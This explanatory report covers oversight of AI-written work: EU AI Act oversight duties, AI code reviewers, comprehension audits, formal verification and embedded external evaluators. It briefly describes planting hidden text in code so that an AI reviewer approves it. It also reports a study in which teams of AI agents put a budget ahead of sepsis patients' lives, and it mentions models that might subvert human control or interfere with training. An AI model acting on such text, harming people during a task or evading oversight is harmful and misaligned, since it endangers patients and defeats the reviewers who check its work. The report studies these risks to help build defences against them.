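Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

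These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed them this year, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change.

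Article 14 mostly doesn't cover what an AI system produces. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. A tool that helps a judge research the law is on the high-risk list, but one that helps a lawyer draft a brief or a contract generally isn't. An AI system that controls the pressure in a city's water supply may count as a safety component, but one that designed the pipes probably doesn't. A company that asks a coding agent for a payroll program would normally have no Article 14 duties for the agent or the program. If the agent instead wrote an AI system for screening job applicants, that system would be high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of who or what wrote it.

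### Understanding, procedure or liability

The professions therefore ask for quite different things when somebody signs or approves.

| Who approves | What they must do | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer signing a US federal court filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | Procedure |
| Party signing a contract | Agree to its terms | Liability |
| Engineer sealing plans | Direct the design and understand the result | Understanding |
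| Regulator approving a medicine | Judge the results of staged tests | Procedure |
| Overseer of a high-risk AI system in the EU, from 2027 | Understand the system's limits and be able to override it | Understanding of the system, but not of how it reached each output |

Lawyers and engineers can also face penalties or lawsuits for poor work, so most of these rules include some liability. Liability works best when the harm appears soon and someone can trace it to the signer, as with a fake citation, but poorly when a contract clause causes trouble after eight years.

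Engineers have the most demanding rule, but it is hard to enforce. A client can see that dimensions are misaligned but can't tell whether the engineer understood the plans before sealing them. If the AI's groundwater plans had happened to be correct, the same cursory review would probably never have reached the ethics board. Lawyers' duty to check that the cases they cite exist is much less demanding, and the opposing side can check in a few minutes whether they met it.

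## Alternatives to line-by-line human approval and the evidence for them

A professional engineer has to understand the plans she seals, but her client can't easily check that she does. Companies that approve AI-written work have the same problem with their reviewers, who have far more material to understand. These companies could have other AI systems review the work, test whether their staff understand it, ask for a mathematical proof that it is correct, limit the damage a mistake can do, or have outsiders judge it.

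### The case for AI reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code changes. An AI agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error that a human reviewer is unlikely to find. The reviewer tends to approve the change because the code looks right and the tests pass, and everyone else then assumes that someone has checked it. As AI writes more code, the review queue grows and reviewers become more hurried. The company loses much of the speed it gained from AI and gets little assurance that the code is correct.

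Monperrus thinks human review was overrated even before AI. He cites a 2015 Microsoft study that found reviews rarely caught deep errors in logic and were more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. An AI reviewer can examine the history of every function a change touches, run the tests and write a fix, at any hour. He would let AI agents approve routine changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

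The experiments described earlier support Monperrus's low opinion of human reviewers, who failed to fix most of the silent defects in one study and accepted half of the wrong assertions in another. But those experiments don't show that AI reviewers do better, and Monperrus reports no experiment of his own. His plan also depends on a person or agent recognising which changes are risky. Even a routine change can be risky, as with the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs.

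Anthropic has some evidence that AI review catches bugs that engineers miss. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that engineers had let through and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

That is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a weaker reason to remove the human one. Bugs that human reviewers caught never caused an incident, so the analysis can't show how many of them Claude would have missed. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the tool objected to sound changes, which matters because a reviewer that objected to everything would have caught every bug.

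### How many wrong patches AI reviewers accept

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error using 90 AI-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check by the researchers found 55 wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests, but couldn't see the official fix or go online.

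| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost per review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all the settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 59% of the time and rejected correct ones 9% of the time. In a larger collection of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, about one in six is wrong. AI review with these average error rates would cut the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 17% to about 11%. Programmers who judged AI-written assertions achieved a similar proportional reduction, from 10% to 7% in the earlier example, though the tasks were quite different.

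The AI reviewers may have done better than these figures show. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically clear for any model. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose tool uses AI to review every code submission, so their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard goes against their commercial interest.

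Other studies suggest that AI reviewers raise many objections that somebody then has to sort through. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and raised many issues that the human reviewers had not mentioned, about 40% of which were meaningful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Benchmarks made of artificial examples can also overstate how well AI reviewers perform. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), their performance dropped sharply on real pull requests.

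### Several reviewers with the same blind spots

Monperrus recommends requiring several independent AI reviewers, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This is his reply to the objection that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect unlike those in its training data. At a few cents per review, a company can afford to run several on every change. He also accepts that a model may overlook the same kinds of security flaw that it tends to write, and would leave security approval to specialised AI reviewers.

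*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. Two reviews by the outside model were not significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

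Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. If this is also true of code review, better models will miss fewer flaws, but adding a second model as a reviewer will help less.

A malicious contributor can also hide text in the code that instructs an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem. Human reviewers aren't vulnerable to this attack, though they have other weaknesses.

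### Teams of agents that check less

Some developers go further and divide the whole job among a team of agents, with one writing tests and another reviewing code. Seemann, who was sceptical at first, notes that people who do this report good results. The results of a controlled study were less encouraging.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between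 saving lives and staying within budget.

Teams put the budget ahead of patients' lives more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

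The agents' transcripts suggest that teams did worse because each coder mostly kept to its own part. Teams were therefore less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the gap was only 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

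Srinivasan and colleagues then tried three kinds of review: separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. They also repeated each with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the entire program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

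All the agents were Claude models, and the tasks tested how they handled a conflict between two goals, not how well they found bugs. But the result is a problem for any company that hopes to make up for weak reviewers by adding more, because nobody approves the whole if each agent approves only its own part. Professional engineers deal with this by putting one person in responsible charge, and the same idea seems to work for AI agents.

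### Comprehension audits, step by step

Bodkin and colleagues do not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding unless somebody can prove that it is adequate. They note that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The person can do all of this without understanding the result. They propose "comprehension audits" that examine the people as well as the code.

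Independent auditors would first spend enough time inside a company to learn its systems and methods, then follow its work and choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs such as a lack of human review. A contribution might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and could include hundreds of code changes. The auditors would study the code, documents and results before telling the people responsible.

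Next, the auditors would call a meeting at short notice so that nobody could cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, the team would explain what its work does, why it chose that design, how the work can fail and what the results mean. Team members could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. The auditors would look for evidence that somebody understood each important aspect of the work when the team approved it.

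The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the contribution until the team had filled the gap in its knowledge. A whole department could lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures, and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team could appeal to a review board. Team members would face no disciplinary action or worse performance reviews, which should give them less reason to bluff.

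A company would need few random audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and the company needs 90 to reach 99%.

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits instead of 17. The method is better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size. One failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate of anything from under 1% to almost 29%, so a company couldn't tell from a few quarters of results whether its staff were getting worse.

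Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may go easy on a company if they depend on it for money or access, and suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. They also suggest holding the team collectively responsible and protecting individuals from retaliation, to avoid scapegoating, where a person takes the blame for a system they could not control. This may be hard to maintain when one engineer's poor answer has delayed a major release.

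The audits might also measure the wrong thing. Understanding how the constant proportion debt obligation worked did not enable analysts to predict how credit markets would move, and an engineer could explain every part of a change without foreseeing how it would interact with two other systems. But a team that understands its work should at least find the cause of a failure faster. No company has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. A pilot could test the idea by comparing later defects in contributions that passed and those that failed.

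### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed a day later. OpenAI published both proofs, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

Few people could follow the argument, but others can accept it without doing so. A Lean proof consists of very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that every step obeys a fixed set of logical rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from an AI system trying to deceive its users. A person who accepts the result has to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine and for other programmers to rewrite independently as a cross-check. Somebody also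 has to confirm that the Lean statement really is the local smoothing conjecture, which takes expertise, but far less than following the proof.

Programmers can do the same with software by proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The tamper-resistant securities described earlier apply the same principle to finance. The weak point is the specification, as can be seen in a very small program.

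Suppose a hospital gives a medicine at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 100 milligrams. The program is

dose(w) = min(2 × w, 100),

and the specification requires that, for every positive number w, the result is no more than 2 × w and no more than 100. The proof takes one line, because the smaller of two numbers can't be greater than either of them. A nurse then enters the weight of a 20-kilogram child in pounds, as 44. The program returns 88 milligrams, more than double the correct dose of 40. Since 88 is exactly twice 44 and less than 100, the program has met its specification, which covers numbers but not units. A program that always returned zero would meet it too, and the child would get no medicine at all.

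Mistakes like this happen in practice. Seemann cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327.6 million loss. NASA lost it in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

Verified software has a good record on what its proofs cover. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs by testing compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, and found no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered. A 2017 study of three verified systems for coordinating networks of computers found 16 bugs, which came from mistakes in the specifications, in the checking tools, or in assumptions about the unverified software around the proved parts.

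The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the amount of work it took. In 2009, researchers verified the seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. AI is now greatly reducing that work. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a test that gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and required a program and a proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Current models would probably do far better, since they can produce new research proofs.

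But the test supplied the specifications, which somebody has to write in ordinary work. AI can draft them, but a person still has to judge whether they are right, which programmers did poorly in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. One way to check a specification is to look for bad programs that would meet it, such as the zero-dose program. An AI system could generate hundreds, and the reviewer would only have to decide whether each one is acceptable. Formal verification is therefore most promising for compilers, payment systems and other software whose purpose people can state exactly. It is much less useful for a supply contract, where the parties may disagree about what a clause should achieve.

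### A named person who answers for the code

The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have kept the human signature and tried to make it a stronger guarantee. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that accompanies each contribution, because only a person can legally certify it. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, make sure that it complies with the project's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

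According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's rules on AI code grew out of a 2025 meeting of senior developers, who agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line.

By adding the sign-off line, a contributor mainly confirms that they have the right to submit the code under an open-source licence, not that the code works. The contributor's duty to review AI-written code is more useful because it gives other developers someone to question. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues often complained that AI-written changes came without anyone to question. But a maintainer can't see whether the contributor read the code, and the developer who drafted the rules did not promise to enforce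 them. Linux also comes without a warranty, so a careless contributor risks a bad reputation more than a lawsuit.

The consequences could be heavier for commercial software. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer who blames the AI, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." He still expects people to take the risk. If one release in a thousand goes wrong, a developer who approves releases without reading them will usually get away with it for years.

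### Smaller changes, staged releases and caps on losses

Companies can also make each approval less demanding by keeping changes small. A 2018 study of code review at Google found that the median change had 24 lines. In the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues examined, the average reviewed change with AI help had 772 lines in June 2026. A few huge changes can raise an average much more than a median, but the difference still suggests that many AI-written changes could be smaller. An engineer can ask an agent to split its work into changes that each do one thing. This doesn't reduce the total reading, though, and a reviewer who sees the pieces separately may never consider how they work together.

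Staged release, in which a change goes to a small share of users first, limits the number of people a mistake can hurt. Suppose a shop takes a million orders a day and a new bug ruins one in a thousand. Releasing the change to everybody at once would ruin about 1,000 orders on the first day. Starting with 1% of orders would ruin about ten, which is enough to reveal the problem if somebody is watching for it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and it afterwards introduced staged releases for such updates. Staged release works badly when a bug appears only under rare conditions, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage.

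A cap on withdrawals can limit losses even when nobody notices the flaw in time to stop the first theft. KelpDAO lost $292 million, although it blocked further activity within the hour. If its contracts had released no more than $10 million an hour, it would have lost roughly that amount. Caps inconvenience honest customers who want to withdraw large sums, especially in a panic. The people who can raise a cap also become targets, and attackers emptied Drift by taking over this kind of administrative power.

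These limits can reduce harm even when no one understands the flaw beforehand. Most of the evidence for them comes from individual incidents, so it is hard to estimate how much harm they prevent on average. They are least useful when the harm appears slowly or can't be reversed. For example, a lawyer can't test a ten-year contract on a small scale before it is signed.

### Rating agencies after 2008

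The quality of outside approval depends on the arrangements approvers work under, and after the financial crisis lawmakers tried to improve these arrangements for rating agencies. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies every year and required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. It also made agencies easier to sue if issuers quoted their ratings in the legal documents for a sale of securities.

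The rating agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required many sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose those ratings, so the sellers could no longer issue new securities. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, and it later extended this exemption indefinitely. The law had tried to make the agencies take responsibility for their ratings, but the market depended on the ratings so heavily that the agencies could refuse.

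Congress also considered having a public board choose the agency for each structured deal, but only required a study. The SEC never set up such a system, so the issuer-pays conflict remains. In 2013 the European Union went further and required two agencies to rate each structured product. For resecuritisations, the category that includes CDO-squareds, it also limited how long an issuer could keep using the same agency.

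The reforms seem to have made American agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in a 2015 study that after Dodd-Frank the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information. An agency that fears lawsuits can protect itself by rating everything a little lower, without understanding the bonds any better. The study covered ordinary corporate bonds, so the effect on structured securities may have been different.

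### Bank rules that leave out generative AI

US banks have faced a similar problem with the models they use to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose. From 2011, supervisors expected a bank to have each important model checked by people who had not built it and had no stake in its use. The validators were supposed to examine the model's logic and data and compare its forecasts with what happened. They were also supposed to have enough standing to challenge the people who relied on the model. Witt's group at Moody's, which had no research staff and guessed its early correlations, would have struggled to meet that standard.

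Regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new version still calls for clear accountability, effective independent challenge and oversight of outside suppliers, according to regalert.today's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker (2026) complains that bankers now have to sort out many of the risks themselves.

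As worded, the exclusion applies to the AI models. If a bank asks an AI agent to write an ordinary credit-scoring model, that model is presumably still covered, and a validator can test it against past loans, whoever wrote it. It is less clear what the bank should do about the agent or a chatbot that advises its loan officers.

The guidance has also become weaker for the models it does cover. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the regulators, said that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG (2026) says supervisors can still object when poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which could lead to rules later.

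### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its findings. Six people from METR now have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

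Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. External evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. By then, the company might have been using the model internally for a long time, and a dangerous model could already have done harm or interfered with the training of its successor. Evaluators also can't judge a company's monitoring and procedures by testing only the model.

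According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This avoids the worst feature of the ratings business, where clients paid for the opinions. METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

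However, readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was still more open than a rating agency that kept its model settings secret, because it could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

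Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this might disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. One reply is that METR can publish its criticisms, so Anthropic would lose public trust if it ended the arrangement after a bad report. That gives METR some influence, though much less than a legal power to stop a release.

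OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but considers the four groups credible and their investigations valuable. Apollo also has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Similar explanations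 from smart contract auditors would have helped many of their customers decide whether to deposit money.

None of these evaluators approves individual pieces of AI-written work, so they can't replace the engineer who signs off on a change, but they could find out how reliable that engineer's approval is. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has asked its evaluators to test what staff understand. An evaluator with an employee's access could test this, and could also plant harmless defects in ordinary changes and publish how many the company's reviewers catch.
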